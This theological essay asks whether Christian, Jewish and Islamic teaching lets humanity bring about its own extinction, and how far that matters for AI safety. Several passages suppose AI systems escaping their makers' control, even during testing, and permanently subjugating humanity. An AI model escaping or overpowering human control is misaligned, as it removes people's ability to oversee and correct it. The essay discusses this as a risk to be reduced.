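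Roser suggests that God may want people to hold back because he understands the world better than they do, because overambitious do-gooders wear themselves out, or because holding back teaches trust and humility. He calls these reasons speculative and thinks much remains mysterious. He also says that the Bible approves of planning, and that Christians can ease the tension by taking responsibility in their actions while depending on God in their attitude. But he thinks real trust must also affect their actions to some extent.

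Riedener is not sure that Roser means to disagree with him. If Roser does mean that Christians may check their brakes half as often as atheists, Riedener thinks the position is unstable, because belief in God should either leave ordinary caution unchanged or allow people to abandon it completely. He cannot see why it would justify trusting God only up to a point. Even if it did, he adds, such limited trust would hardly weaken the case for reducing extinction risks.

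The story of Gideon counts against Riedener's either-or, since God leaves him with 300 men rather than none. But Gideon sends the others home because God tells him to, and nobody claims that God has given such an order about AI safety. Jesus's instructions also changed. In the forum post *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, the priest at Durham points out that Jesus first sent the disciples out with no bag or money, and later told them to take both.

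Roser himself notes that people who stop trying to control results seldom trust God instead, and more often carry on thoughtlessly as before. If Christians left AI to God, the companies building it would keep making the decisions.

### What a guarantee leaves open

The angel promised Paul the lives of everyone aboard, but not the ship. A promise that humanity will survive guarantees much less, since it could be kept even if a collapse left few survivors or AI subjugated humanity permanently. If an AI-designed pandemic spared ten thousand people, it would still kill more than 99.999% of those now alive.

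God could keep the promise of survival by sending Christ back just before the last people died. Effective Altruism for Christians' *Can Christians identify as Effective Altruists?* accepts that God guarantees humanity's survival, but denies that it would be fine for humanity to set out on a course of self-destruction that only the Second Coming could stop. Similarly, it would be wrong for a child to set fire to the house even if the parents always came to the rescue.

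Many measures that would make extinction less likely, such as testing dangerous systems before release, would also make these other outcomes less likely. So a Christian who is certain that humanity will survive still has reason to support those measures.

### Certainty in God and in one's own reading

Few people can be completely certain that they have read the promise correctly. To estimate the remaining risk of extinction, a believer can multiply the chance that she has misread the promise by the risk there would be without one. The Christian in the earlier example was 90% sure of the reading and put the risk without a promise at 10%, which gives a remaining risk of 1%. The table below keeps the 10%, varies the believer's confidence, and shows the expected number of deaths in a world of eight billion people. All the figures are illustrative.

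| Confidence in the reading | Remaining risk of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 400 million |
| 90% | 1% | 80 million |
| 99% | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 800,000 |

Confidence in the promise lowers the expected benefit of preventing extinction. If a policy halved the risk of extinction, someone who believed in no promise might expect it to prevent 400 million deaths, while a Christian who was 90% sure of the promise would expect it to prevent only 40 million. She may fairly take that into account when choosing between causes. But the promise does not lower her estimate of the risk that billions will die while some people survive.

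A believer who puts a percentage on God's promise of survival is expressing how far they trust their own reading of it, so the percentage does not imply doubt in God, as some who hold that faith is certain will object. Paul, on the ship, had been told directly what would happen. Calvin thought God always gives his messengers clear signs that a vision is genuine, so they cannot mistake it for a deception. Modern believers have only an inference, and Christians have often been wrong about the last days. Effective Altruism for Christians notes that some have expected the end soon for two thousand years.

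Catholics can reply that they rely on their church's teaching and not on their own reading. That gives them more ground for confidence, but they still have to judge whether the teaching covers human extinction. The priest at Durham accepts the teaching and still thinks that humanity could destroy itself.

A better objection is that God might rescue humanity without having promised to, so 10% is too high even if the believer has misread the texts. A believer who accepts this should use a lower figure, but has no obvious reason to make it very low, because God has allowed plagues that killed a large share of whole populations.

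### What pastors and campaigners say about AI

Christian writers who discuss AI and the end of humanity draw different practical conclusions from God's rule over history. Some mainly offer calm. Compelling Truth grants that great harm may lie ahead, reassures readers that God works everything for the believer's eternal good, and recommends discernment. That comfort does not depend on humanity's survival, since God could give believers eternal good even if everyone on earth had died. Juicy Ecumenism's *Christianity Versus Effective Altruism* (2023) goes further, claiming that scripture shows no concern that we might destroy ourselves, because God will bring the world to an end. It still calls for wise thinking about technology, but it would be hard to see why this mattered if the danger were really of no concern to God.

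In *Will Humanity Face Extinction?*, an older Christ and Pop Culture essay on Bostrom's work, the writer admits that he does not get very worked up about AI because he assumes Christ will return before it could wipe people out. He then asks how this attitude looks to neighbours who do not share his faith, and whether it confirms Rousseau's complaint that Christians do their duty without caring how things turn out in this world.

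For others, the same belief is a reason both to stay calm and to act. Wells is sure that AI will not end the world, but he still wants safeguards. He quotes the First Letter of Peter, which gives the nearness of the end as a reason to be alert and sober. He advises Christians, in fairly general terms, to think carefully and pray. Effective Altruism for Christians is more specific, treating work on AI safety as a responsible use of technology and a concern for the next few decades.

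The strongest calls for action come from people who say little about God's control of history. In *God, Humanity and AI*, a survey of religious responses to AI, William Jones (2025) recommends licensing, safety standards and legal liability for AI companies. He describes a May 2025 letter to President Trump in which evangelical leaders, including Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wanted the country to develop AI tools quickly to cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". He also reports that the National Association of Evangelicals and other religious groups opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then dropped from a budget bill.

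According to The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Pope Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* that humanity faces "a pivotal choice" over AI and must choose a path that protects people from its dangers.

Jones does not discuss whether God would let humanity die out, and his proposals do not depend on the answer. He worries about lost jobs, manipulated children, concentrated power and machines that escape human control, and God has not promised to prevent any of those.

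## The argument that humanity can end itself

Some theologians think that God has not promised to prevent human extinction. They came to this view largely because of nuclear weapons. In August 1945 the Church Times, an Anglican newspaper, wrote that human society now had the power to destroy itself and much other life on earth. Later that month Geoffrey Fisher, the Archbishop of Canterbury, wrote that humanity had taken another long step towards the abyss, and doubted that it could recover from another major war (*Primate's Views*). In December 1946 the Archbishop of York said that the human race was in more danger of extinction than at any time since the first people appeared, according to *Deadliness of Weapon*, a newspaper report of his speech.

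A warning about the bomb can leave open whether God would step in. Fisher took up that question in 1958.

### Fisher's reply to Toynbee

The writer Philip Toynbee argued that nuclear war would be so terrible that the only solution was to disarm at once and make peace with the Russians on any terms, even surrender. He published his essay in *The Fearful Choice* with replies from others, including Fisher. Time magazine quoted Fisher's conviction that "it is never right to settle any policy simply out of fear". *The Politics of Fear* (1960), an article in the American magazine *Worldview*, quotes Fisher's reply that "for all I know it is within the providence of God" for the human race to destroy itself by nuclear war. He added that there was no evidence that humanity would last for ever, and plenty in scripture to suggest the opposite.

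The words "for all I know" make this a modest claim. Fisher said only that he knew of nothing to rule out God's allowing extinction, so an opponent has to produce a promise that does. His appeal to scripture is weaker, because the Bible suggests that human life on the present earth will end but attributes that ending to God. *Responsibility of Christians* reports that Fisher himself said in a sermon at Auckland in December 1950 that the world would end by an act of God and not through some accident of physics.

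The two statements are compatible if God might end history through what people do. In the same sermon, Fisher said that people make history under God's control. He also said that nobody should take the picture of Christ coming on the clouds literally, so he had less reason than most Christians to think that someone must be left alive to see Christ return.

Fisher did not conclude that governments should avoid nuclear war whatever the alternative. In *So farewell, John Bull*, Anderson recalls another of his remarks from the 1950s, that the worst the bomb could do was to sweep a great many people at once into the next world, where they would all go eventually. The Freethinker (1958), a British secularist weekly, accused Christianity, as the archbishop represented it, of a "downright malevolent attitude". The accusation was unfair to a man who in 1945 had called the use of the bomb shameful,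 and a Christian could reasonably weigh the evil of tyranny against the risk of war. But someone who believes that humanity can destroy itself may still accept a high risk of it if they also believe that God would govern events even then and that the dead would live on.

### Kaufman's case against relying on God

The Harvard theologian Gordon Kaufman thought that trust in God's control of history was part of the danger. He sketched the argument in his 1982 presidential address to the American Academy of Religion, published as *Nuclear Eschatology and the Study of Religion* (1983), and developed it in lectures at Manchester and then in *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985). *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On* (James, 2025), by a Presbyterian pastor who has written a book on Kaufman, retraces and criticises the argument.

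Kaufman starts from how human actions affect later ones. People who act well usually become better able to act, while people who act badly can lose some of that ability or take it from their neighbours. Nuclear weapons make possible an act that would end all human action. James compares this to the terror Jean-Paul Sartre described in someone crossing a bridge who realises that nothing prevents him from jumping. But when one person jumps, others remain who can learn from the death and go on caring about what that person cared about. If the whole species killed itself, nobody would be left to do either, and Kaufman concludes that nothing could redeem the disaster.

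The idea that humanity can end itself conflicts with two traditional beliefs, that God rules history and that he is guiding it towards redemption. Kaufman thought the first belief did harm, because someone who assumes that God will never let humanity destroy itself sees no need to face the danger and may fail to do what only people can do. In his view, people alone are responsible for whether the species survives.

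The letters that John Austin Baker, Bishop of Salisbury, received in the early 1980s give this some support. Baker had chaired the working party behind *The Church and the Bomb* (1982), which urged Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, and the Church of England's governing synod debated the subject in February 1983. In *Theology and Nuclear Weapons*, Baker (1983) describes correspondents who were sure that God was in control. Some expected him to prevent a nuclear war by a miracle, some thought that if war came it would be his will, and others believed that he would protect the country if it disarmed. Baker observed that none of them needed to worry, whatever governments decided.

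He did not say how many letters there were, so they show only that some people reasoned this way. They also suggest that Kaufman's worry applies to Fisher's position, because a person who thinks a nuclear war would be God's will has as good an excuse for doing nothing as one who thinks God will prevent it.

However, a belief can be dangerous and still be true. Kaufman answered that theologians should judge the word "God" by what it does in people's lives. For him its main use was to remind people that their powers are limited and their values open to question, so an idea of God that makes people complacent has failed. A Christian who thinks God has actually made promises will not accept this standard. She can agree that many people misuse the promise of survival and still believe it.

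### Replies to Kaufman

Some theologians took up Kaufman's challenge. In *Models of God* (1987), Sallie McFague agreed that picturing God as an almighty king discouraged people from taking responsibility in a nuclear age, and she proposed picturing God as mother, lover and friend instead.

James is more doubtful. He objects mainly that Kaufman treats divine and human power as shares of a fixed total, so that God loses whatever people gain. James prefers the theologian Kathryn Tanner's view that God's action gives people the power to act and does not compete with it. If she is right, humanity's ability to kill itself does not show that God has lost control of history. But her view does not guarantee survival either, since God would also be the source of the powers that people misuse. It removes Kaufman's reason for giving up God's sovereignty, though his warning about complacency still applies.

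James also questions whether the nuclear age was as new as Kaufman claimed, since several stories in Genesis describe people ruining themselves by trying to exceed their limits. They do, but some people always survive. James has a better point about urgency. Kaufman refused to consider a life after death because he thought hoping for one would weaken efforts to prevent catastrophe. James replies that people cope better with danger when they are calm, and that it is better to be confident that good will finally triumph than to fend off destruction for as long as possible, knowing the effort must fail. Which attitude makes people act more wisely is a psychological question that neither theologian can settle by argument.

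Kaufman's later work made extinction seem less exceptional. In *In Face of Mystery* (1993) he identified God with creativity, the continual appearance of new things and new values in the universe, which would go on without human beings. By 2006 he had concluded that every human story of redemption eventually ends. James infers that the bomb had changed less than the younger Kaufman supposed, because humanity was always going to die out. This inference is weak, since it would still matter if humanity destroyed itself, just as murder matters even though everyone dies.

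Baker instead objected to the common habit of treating nuclear extinction as the end of the world foretold in scripture. He argued that the biblical writers meant the end of the whole created order, which nothing people do with nuclear weapons could advance or delay "by one micro-second". He thought that belief in resurrection, judgment and eternal life already covers any fate people could bring on themselves. On this account, humanity could die out and God could still bring the universe to its appointed end long afterwards. This is probably the simplest way to hold the possibility view and keep a belief in the last things, but it is hard to reconcile with Paul's "we who are alive". Baker could accept that difficulty more easily than most, because he thought that the Bible contains incompatible pictures of God and that Christians have to choose between them.

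### Wygnański's argument

Peter Wygnański, the priest at Durham whose essay provoked the former Catholic's defence of the guarantee view, keeps far more of traditional doctrine than Kaufman. He believes in providence and expects Christ to return. He wrote *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future* for a Catholic publication and shared it on the forum in November 2022 as *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*. In it he tries to show that a Catholic can accept that humanity might destroy itself without giving up either belief.

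Wygnański begins with the power that nuclear weapons gave people. The German philosopher Günther Anders called it a *potestas annihilationis*, a power to annihilate, and Wygnański contrasts it with God's power to create from nothing. He takes the phrase from the Protestant theologian Ulrich Körtner's discussion of Anders in *The End of the World* (1995). Anders also wrote of an apocalypse without a kingdom, meaning an end of the world that leads to nothing better. If Christians are right about God, the comparison with God's power is an exaggeration, because people could kill everyone but could not stop God from raising the dead. Their power would be final only in the view of someone who, like Anders, did not expect a resurrection.

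According to Wygnański, theologians worked out the church's doctrines when nobody could conceive of humanity having the power to end itself. Earlier generations could do almost nothing to shorten or lengthen humanity's future, so they were right simply to trust God with it. Now that trust has to go along with the knowledge that human choices could end the species. To show how unthinkable this once was, he says that Aquinas, in his disputed questions on truth, *De Veritate*, considered a cosmos without humanity an impossible supposition.

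This seems to be a misreading. In the passage that Wygnański appears to mean, Aquinas says that things would still be true if there were no human minds, because they would still correspond to God's mind. He calls it impossible for things to remain if there were no mind at all, including God's. So Aquinas could imagine a world without people, and he used it as an example. Wygnański's broader point still holds, because Aquinas was not asking whether people might bring such a world about and had no reason to ask.

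Wygnański then quotes the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, who held that what is undoubtedly true in science cannot be wrong in theology. But science has shown at most that people can acquire the means to kill everyone. Science cannot settle whether God would let them use those means, so a defender of the guarantee view can accept all the physics.

Wygnański compares humanity to a person to argue that God might let it end itself. Catholics believe that God calls each person to holiness, and that a person can refuse or squander the call despite God's help. Wygnański quotes Augustine, who thought that nobody can persevere in faith without God's gift, but that anyone who fails to persevere is still at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord has likened humanity to an adolescent old enough to get into serious trouble. Wygnański adds that this adolescent has a calling from God, and argues that humanity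 too can fail to become what God wants it to be.

Wygnański objects to presuming that Christ will rescue humanity at the last minute, but his objection depends on what causes the disaster. If a natural disaster had threatened to end human history in an earlier age, believers could have taken it as the end God had appointed. He thinks they cannot simply say the same of a disaster that people cause. Following Christopher Hays and his colleagues, who argue that God has not fixed the date of the end, he holds that the end depends on humanity doing God's will, and he sees no reason why humanity's failure should also bring it on. In his view, calling self-destruction the foretold catastrophe would only excuse people from responsibility.

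Wygnański's argument does not rule out a rescue, even if believers cannot presume one. He also does not explain what Christ's return would be like if it came after extinction. Like Fisher, he puts the burden of proof on those who feel sure of survival.

Finally, Wygnański has to show that Catholic teaching can absorb this change. He relies on John Henry Newman, an Anglican priest who became a Catholic and later a cardinal. Newman's *Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845) gives seven tests for telling a genuine development of the church's teaching from a corruption of it. Wygnański uses two of them, that a genuine development can assimilate new knowledge and that it keeps the same principles. He proposes that theology should assimilate the knowledge that humanity can destroy itself, and that the result will be a genuine development as long as it keeps the church's principles.

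Another of Newman's tests, that a genuine development must preserve what the church taught before, is harder to pass. If the creed's promise that Christ will judge the living commits the church to believing that some people will survive, then admitting that there might be no survivors would reverse that teaching. Newman's tests cannot settle the dispute, because the result depends on how one reads the creed. An Anglo-Catholic who commented on the essay called Newman's theory dubious and thought the argument stood well without it. Wygnański replied that Catholic theologians have to work hard to justify saying anything new, and that he was using Newman rather loosely, as an accepted way to do that.

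### The exchange beneath the essay

Besides appealing to the creeds, the former Catholic argued that awareness of human extinction is purely secular, that it arose from the decline of religious belief, and that Christianity cannot accept it and remain Christian. The history does not support this very well, since Anglican bishops and a church newspaper were warning of extinction within about a year of Hiroshima. Even if secular thinkers had the idea first, that would not make it false.

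His argument about providence is stronger. Another reader had suggested that God's prophecies come true through what people freely do. The former Catholic agreed that providence works with human freedom, but pointed out that Christians also believe God is at work in the world at every moment. If everyone died before Christ returned, God would not have acted as he had promised. Wygnański's argument requires extinction to be humanity's failure alone, and on this view it would not be.

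Wygnański answered by returning to his comparison with individuals. Theologians have proposed many ways of reconciling providence with individual failure, so he was optimistic that they could do the same for the species, though he expected this to take many people.

The strongest objection to the comparison is the former Catholic's point that scripture foretells the loss of some individuals but not of the species. Wygnański did not answer this objection in the thread.

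The objection is sound, and Catholic teaching makes it stronger. It holds that any Christian may lose the faith, as whole regions have, but that the church will last until the end of time. If that is right, the failure of individuals is no evidence that the species can fail, because a church on earth needs human members.

The comparison has a further weakness that nobody raised in the exchange. A person who squanders a calling does so by their own choices, but humanity does not choose as one person does. A few engineers or generals could end the lives of eight billion people who had no say. Calling this humanity's failure to answer God's call blames the victims along with the culprits. It is also harder to explain why God would permit this, since he would not just be respecting the choices of those who died.

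Wygnański's comparison still rules out one popular argument for the guarantee view, that humanity will survive because God loves people and wants them to flourish. God also wants each person to be saved, and most Christians believe that not everyone will be. His love alone therefore cannot guarantee survival, and anyone who believes in a guarantee has to base it on the texts about Christ's return. To answer those texts, Wygnański would have to read them as Paul's assumptions, treat them as conditional, or accept, as Baker does, that God could complete his purposes after the last human dies.

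### From the bomb to AI

Wygnański's 2022 essay already lists uncontrolled AI, along with engineered pandemics and climate change, among the ways people might end their own history. Morris, in *Priest from East Anglia awarded Vatican Research Scholarship*, quotes him naming "unregulated artificial intelligence development" as one of the threats that make humanity the greatest danger to itself. Wygnański (2024) discusses AI again in a peer-reviewed article, *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future*, but does not resume the dispute about Christ's return. He notes that humanity's new power raises difficult questions about providence, then turns to why people who accept that they should protect future generations so seldom make sacrifices for them. James thinks the growing number of non-nuclear threats makes Kaufman's concern more credible, though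 he does not name AI among them.

Kaufman's account of human action fits AI at least as well as it fits nuclear weapons. Developers who release a system that nobody can switch off have reduced everyone's ability to act, even if nobody dies. His argument therefore covers both extinction and the permanent AI control that Christiano fears.

The comparison with suicide fits AI less well than it fits nuclear war. Someone has to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but an AI could kill everyone without its makers intending it. That would be more like a man who falls asleep while smoking and burns down the house with his family in it, since he is responsible for the fire but did not choose it. Wygnański's picture of humanity as a young person with more power than judgment suits this case better than Kaufman's, because young people often die through recklessness without wanting to die.

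## Jewish sources on whether humanity can destroy the world

Christians who think humanity will survive rely mainly on New Testament texts about Christ's return, which Jews do not accept as scripture. Jewish writers can draw on the promise to Noah, the prophecies about Israel and the Messiah, and a large body of rabbinic interpretation. The ancient rabbis often discussed whether God might destroy the world. They lived when nobody had the means to kill everyone, and only a few passages touch on whether people might destroy the world.

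### The oath after the flood

The rabbis usually follow Isaiah in calling God's covenant with Noah an oath, and they asked exactly what it ruled out, as they would with any oath.

One answer comes from a legend in the Babylonian Talmud (Zevachim 116a), a collection of rabbinic law and stories completed around the sixth century. In the legend, the noise of God giving the Torah at Sinai carried across the whole world, and terrified kings asked the prophet Balaam whether another flood was coming. Balaam told them that God had sworn not to send one. They asked about a flood of fire, and he replied that God had already sworn not to destroy all flesh. The English translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, adds "in any manner", which is not in the Hebrew. Balaam takes the phrase about destroying all flesh from Genesis 9:15, where God is speaking of water.

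In a second story, from Sotah 11a (on Sefaria), Pharaoh's advisers look for a way to kill the Israelites that God cannot turn against Egypt. They reject fire and the sword, since Isaiah says God judges with both, and decide to drown the baby boys, because God swore after Noah's flood not to send another. The rabbis give two explanations of their mistake. One is that God swore not to flood the whole world but may still flood one nation. The other is that God will not bring the water to people, but people may come and fall into it, as the Egyptians did at the Red Sea.

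In *Flood Assurance* (2022), Rabbi Chaim Weg contrasts the two stories. Balaam's answer suggests that God will never destroy the world by any means, while the advisers' fear of fire suggests that he swore only against floods. Weg thinks the medieval jurist and philosopher Maimonides must have held the narrower view of the oath, since he wrote in his law code that if the world's sins outweigh its merits, it is destroyed at once. The Maharsha, a Polish commentator who died in 1631, held the wider view. He thought the advisers were right that God would never destroy the whole world, and wrong only to think that Egypt was safe from water. His reading fits the story better, because the advisers were worried about Egypt, not the world. Weg's inference about Maimonides is reasonable but not certain, because Maimonides supports his rule with a verse about Noah's generation and may have been stating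 a principle of justice without asking whether the later oath limits it.

In Genesis Rabbah, a collection from about the fifth century, Abraham raises the same problem when he pleads for Sodom. He reminds God of the oath and asks whether God means to evade it by sending fire instead of water. God burns Sodom anyway, which suggests that the rabbis thought the oath permitted local destruction.

All these readings concern what God might do. The second explanation in Sotah comes closest to the idea that people could bring on themselves a disaster that God has sworn not to bring. It is a slight basis for a doctrine, because it concerns one army, and in the verse the rabbis quote, God still overthrows the Egyptians. But the reasoning would extend to a larger disaster, because swearing not to cause a disaster does not oblige God to stop people from causing it themselves.

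Genesis 9 restrains people only by a command. Just before the covenant, God forbids the shedding of human blood, and the rabbis held that this law binds all of Noah's descendants, which means everyone. Killing all of humanity would break it, but people have broken it ever since. A writer for the interfaith Parliament of the World's Religions says that God limited his own power after the flood, but people now have the power to destroy all of creation. *Flood, Ark, Rainbow*, from The Shalom Center, an American Jewish peace and environmental group, describes the flood of fire as one that people make, through nuclear war or ecological damage.

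### Six thousand years

Some rabbis expected the present world to last for a fixed time. In Sanhedrin 97a Rav Katina teaches that it will exist for six thousand years and lie desolate for one thousand, citing Isaiah's prophecy that "the Lord alone shall be exalted in that day." Abaye, another Babylonian rabbi, expected two thousand years of desolation. A third teaching divides the six thousand years into two thousand of chaos, two thousand of Torah and two thousand of the Messiah's days, and adds that some of the Messiah's years have already passed without him because of people's sins.

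The six thousandth year of the traditional Jewish calendar ends in 2240, so a reader who takes Rav Katina literally could conclude that humanity has about two more centuries, whatever AI developers do. But Rav Katina expects God to bring the desolation, and gives no reason to think that people will cause it. He also may not mean that nobody will be left. A few pages earlier, the rabbis ask what will happen, while God renews his world, to the righteous he has raised from the dead, and answer that he will give them wings to fly above the water. Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi, matched the millennia to the days of creation, and identified the seventh, the Sabbath, with the world to come rather than with a catastrophe.

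Maimonides denied that the world has to end. In the *Guide of the Perplexed* (II.27-29), finished around 1190, he accepts Aristotle's principle that whatever comes into being must pass away, but only for things that arise in the course of nature. He argues that God made the world by his will, so it will last if God wills it to. Because he thinks reason cannot discover what God has decided, he turns to scripture, including the statement in Ecclesiastes 1:4 that the earth stands for ever, and concludes that God will preserve the world. He reads the prophets' visions of darkened stars and collapsing skies as descriptions of the fall of kingdoms such as Babylon, comparing them to an Arabic idiom in which a ruined man's sky has fallen on his earth. He calls Rav Katina's saying that the world will lie waste for a thousand years one man's opinion, and adds that such a world would still exist, since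 time would be passing in it.

Maimonides argued that the heavens and the earth are permanent, but the earth could stand for ever with nobody on it. In Ecclesiastes, generations come and go in the same verse in which the earth stands for ever. Maimonides assumed, as Aristotle did, that species are permanent, but he was not asking whether people could end their own. Still, in his law code he tells each person to picture the world's merits and sins as evenly balanced, so that their next sin could bring destruction on everyone.

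### God's warning to Adam

Ecclesiastes Rabbah, which Sefaria's *Kohelet Rabbah* dates to between the sixth and eighth centuries, comes nearer to the modern fear that humanity could destroy the world. In its commentary on Ecclesiastes 7:13, God leads Adam around the trees of Eden and says he made everything for Adam. God then warns him not to corrupt and destroy the world, because "if you corrupt it, there is no one to repair it after you". The Shalom Hartman Institute's *The Natural World Threatened by Human Destruction* takes this to mean that people can ruin creation but cannot repair it, so they must show restraint.

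There is a good case for reading God's warning to Adam as being about more than litter. Its Hebrew verb for "destroy" shares a root with Rav Katina's word for the desolate world. The warning would make little sense if Adam could not do what it forbids, and God does not promise him that he will step in.

The rest of the passage makes this reading less certain. God goes on to say that Adam would also cause the death of a righteous man, Moses. The rabbis compare Moses to a child born in prison, whose mother died there. When the king passes by, the son asks what crime he has committed, and the king answers that he is there for his mother's. The passage is thus about how Adam's sin brought death to people who had not committed it. The world survived that sin, so the rabbis cannot have thought it would end the world outright. They may have used "destruction" to mean lasting damage.

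A Hebrew teaching sheet on Sefaria gives both halves of the passage and asks students whether the second has anything to do with sustainability. It does in one respect, since in both halves the harm falls on people who had no say. But the passage is weak evidence about extinction. It shows that the rabbis thought people could damage the world beyond human repair, but not that they imagined humanity causing its own extinction.

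### The Messiah and the bomb

Nuclear weapons led some Jews to ask whether their faith ruled out human extinction. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (2018), a contributor recalled hearing Rabbi Shlomo Wolbe, an influential Israeli teacher of ethics, tell an audience in about 1981 that there would never be a nuclear extinction. Wolbe said he was no prophet but could be confident, because good must finally triumph and bring in the age of the Messiah. If nuclear war killed everyone, evil would have won and the prophecies would never come true. Another contributor recalled hearing Rabbi Manis Friedman say much the same. These recollections are anonymous, and the one about Wolbe was nearly forty years old, so they are better evidence that the argument circulated than of either rabbi's exact words.

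Wolbe's argument is stronger than any appeal to Noah. Jews have traditionally expected the Messiah to be a human descendant of King David, who cannot be born if nobody is alive. This is a reply to the objection that God could reverse the victory of evil by raising the dead. Wolbe also assumes that the prophecies cannot fail. Maimonides held that God never withdraws a good promise made through a prophet, though he allowed that a prophet's threat may go unfulfilled, as Jonah's did.

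God's promises to Israel also suggest that humanity will not die out. One reader on the site quoted Leviticus 26:44, where God says that even in exile he will not reject the Israelites so as to destroy them completely. Jeremiah 31:35-36 gives stronger support, because God says there that Israel will remain a nation for as long as the sun, moon and stars keep their order. He does not limit this promise to floods or to his own actions, so it would fail if humanity died out while the sun still shone.

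In *Rav Avigdor Miller on the Threat of Nuclear War*, the American Orthodox rabbi Avigdor Miller told a questioner that God had promised only not to send a flood of water. He said that according to the Talmud God could still send a flood of fire, and that nuclear weapons are a reminder of this. In Zevachim 116a, however, kings suggest a flood of fire, and Balaam tells them it will not happen. Miller recommended studying and practising more Torah, and he hoped that the weapons would only ever frighten nations out of going to war.

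Rabbi Aryeh Kaplan, also cited on the site, took a middle position. According to an old saying, the Messiah will come in a generation that is liable to destruction. Kaplan took this to mean a generation able to destroy itself, but the Hebrew more naturally means one that deserves destruction, as a guilty defendant deserves punishment. Even on Kaplan's reading, the Messiah arrives before the generation destroys itself.

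*Confronting Omnicide* (1991), edited by Daniel Landes, is a collection of Jewish essays on weapons of mass destruction. Omnicide is the killing of everyone. The contributors ranged from Orthodox and liberal rabbis to Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb. Several had already written about how far God protects people from themselves. In *Faith after the Holocaust* (1973), Eliezer Berkovits argued that God must hold back so that people can be free, but must also remain present so that they do not perish through their own folly. Irving Greenberg, writing in the 1980s, thought that God's restraint during the Holocaust called on people to take far more responsibility for fulfilling the covenant. Anyone who agrees with Greenberg has little reason to count on God to rescue humanity from nuclear war. Even Berkovits's view offers individuals little safety, since he was explaining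 how God could have remained present while the Nazis murdered six million Jews.

### Better red than dead?

Much of the Jewish argument over nuclear weapons was about law. Rabbi Yitzhak Grossman's *Up and Atom* (2022) retells its classic exchange, from 1962. Bertrand Russell and other supporters of disarmament held that communist rule would be better than human extinction. Rabbi Maurice Lamm replied in the journal *Tradition* that a Jew may give up everything he has for peace, but not what he is. He seems to have concluded that risking death to preserve the Torah could be right, though he hoped nobody would have to choose.

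Immanuel Jakobovits, later Britain's Chief Rabbi, disagreed. Jewish law lets a householder kill a robber in self-defence, but Jakobovits assumed that it does not let him blow up the house with both of them inside. He concluded that a war likely to destroy both sides, and perhaps the whole human race, could never be justified, and that a country would have to surrender rather than fight one. He also rejected deterrence, because a householder gains nothing from a bomb he has no right to explode. In the passages that Grossman quotes, neither rabbi appeals to the promise to Noah. Both treat the end of humanity as something people could cause and must take into account.

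Grossman objects that an enemy can never be sure the threat is empty, since the other side might follow Lamm rather than Jakobovits. This is a good reply to the claim that such a threat would be useless, but not to the claim that it would be wrong. The Israeli philosopher Moshe Halbertal, who helped write the army's code of ethics, gives a fuller defence of bluffing in Tablet's *Nuclear Options*. He thinks a country may threaten nuclear retaliation as long as it never carries out the threat and does not tell the enemy that it won't.

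JTA's *Orthodox Rabbi Says He Will Appoint Commission to Explore Halachic Implications* quotes Rabbi J. David Bleich, who like Jakobovits wrote for Landes's volume, as saying that self-defence gives no right to sacrifice bystanders. Bleich also used a passage in the Talmud (Shevuot 35b) to argue against any war that kills more than a sixth of the world's people, which today would be more than 1.3 billion. My Jewish Learning's *Jewish Law and Nuclear Warfare* describes the passage as an explicit prohibition, but the rabbi quoted in it says only that a government that kills one in six is not punished, so the prohibition is an inference. The American Reform rabbis of the CCAR were more cautious. They held that people have no inherent right to kill, but that Jewish law can supply only principles and precedents for particular cases.

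### Machines in place of missiles

Wolbe's argument would apply to AI as fully as to nuclear weapons, and it may rule out more than the Christian argument does. Christ could return to judge a humanity that machines had ruled for centuries. But the Talmudic rabbi Samuel said that the only difference between this world and the days of the Messiah is that foreign powers will no longer subjugate Israel. Permanent AI control would make that freedom impossible even if everyone stayed alive. The prophecies would not rule out a long period of subjection first, or a disaster that killed most people.

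Jakobovits's argument applies to a country that builds dangerous AI for fear that a rival will do so first. The government would be defending its people by a method that might kill them along with the enemy and everyone else. Defenders of the policy could answer that these deaths are only a risk, as Lamm's readers might have said of nuclear deterrence. But they could not use Halbertal's bluff, because a missile can deter an enemy without being launched, whereas an AI system could escape its makers while they were still testing it.

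## Islamic sources on the Hour and human-caused destruction

In the Qur'an, as in Genesis, God saves Noah and his companions from the flood, but he does not promise afterwards never to send another. Muslims who ask whether humanity could die out have to start instead from their beliefs about the Hour, when God ends the present world before raising the dead and judging them. When people asked Muhammad when the Hour would come, God told him to reply that only God knew, and that it would come suddenly (7:187).

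Most of the detail comes from hadith, reports of what Muhammad said or did. Each has a chain of the people who passed it on, and scholars grade it largely by how reliable they think those people were. The best grade is *sahih* (sound), followed by *hasan* (good). Parallel Quran's *Sahih Muslim* explains that a grade describes the chain, so two scholars can agree that a report is sound and still disagree about what it means. Sunnis, who make up most of the world's Muslims, give most weight to the ninth-century collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, known as *Sahih al-Bukhari* and *Sahih Muslim*.

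### Who will be alive

Sunni scholars have assembled a rough order of events from many reports. Ignorance and killing spread. A false messiah, the Dajjal, deceives much of the world until Jesus returns and kills him. The hordes of Gog and Magog overrun the earth until God destroys them, and a time of peace follows. Then a gentle wind takes the soul of everyone who has any faith. Those who remain live without religion until an angel blows a trumpet and they all die. So Muslims expect every human being to die, but by God's act, which is not extinction in the sense used here.

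In *Sahih al-Bukhari 7067* Muhammad's companion Ibn Mas'ud recalls him saying that the people alive when the Hour comes will be among the most wicked. Parallel Quran's *Sahih al-Bukhari* notes that al-Bukhari left out the early part of the chain of transmission. This would normally count against a report, but *Sahih Muslim 2949* has nearly the same saying with a full chain and is graded sound. The Arabic there means that the Hour will come only upon the worst of people, so some people must still be alive when it comes. The English translation, that the Hour "would affect (most terribly) the wicked persons", obscures this.

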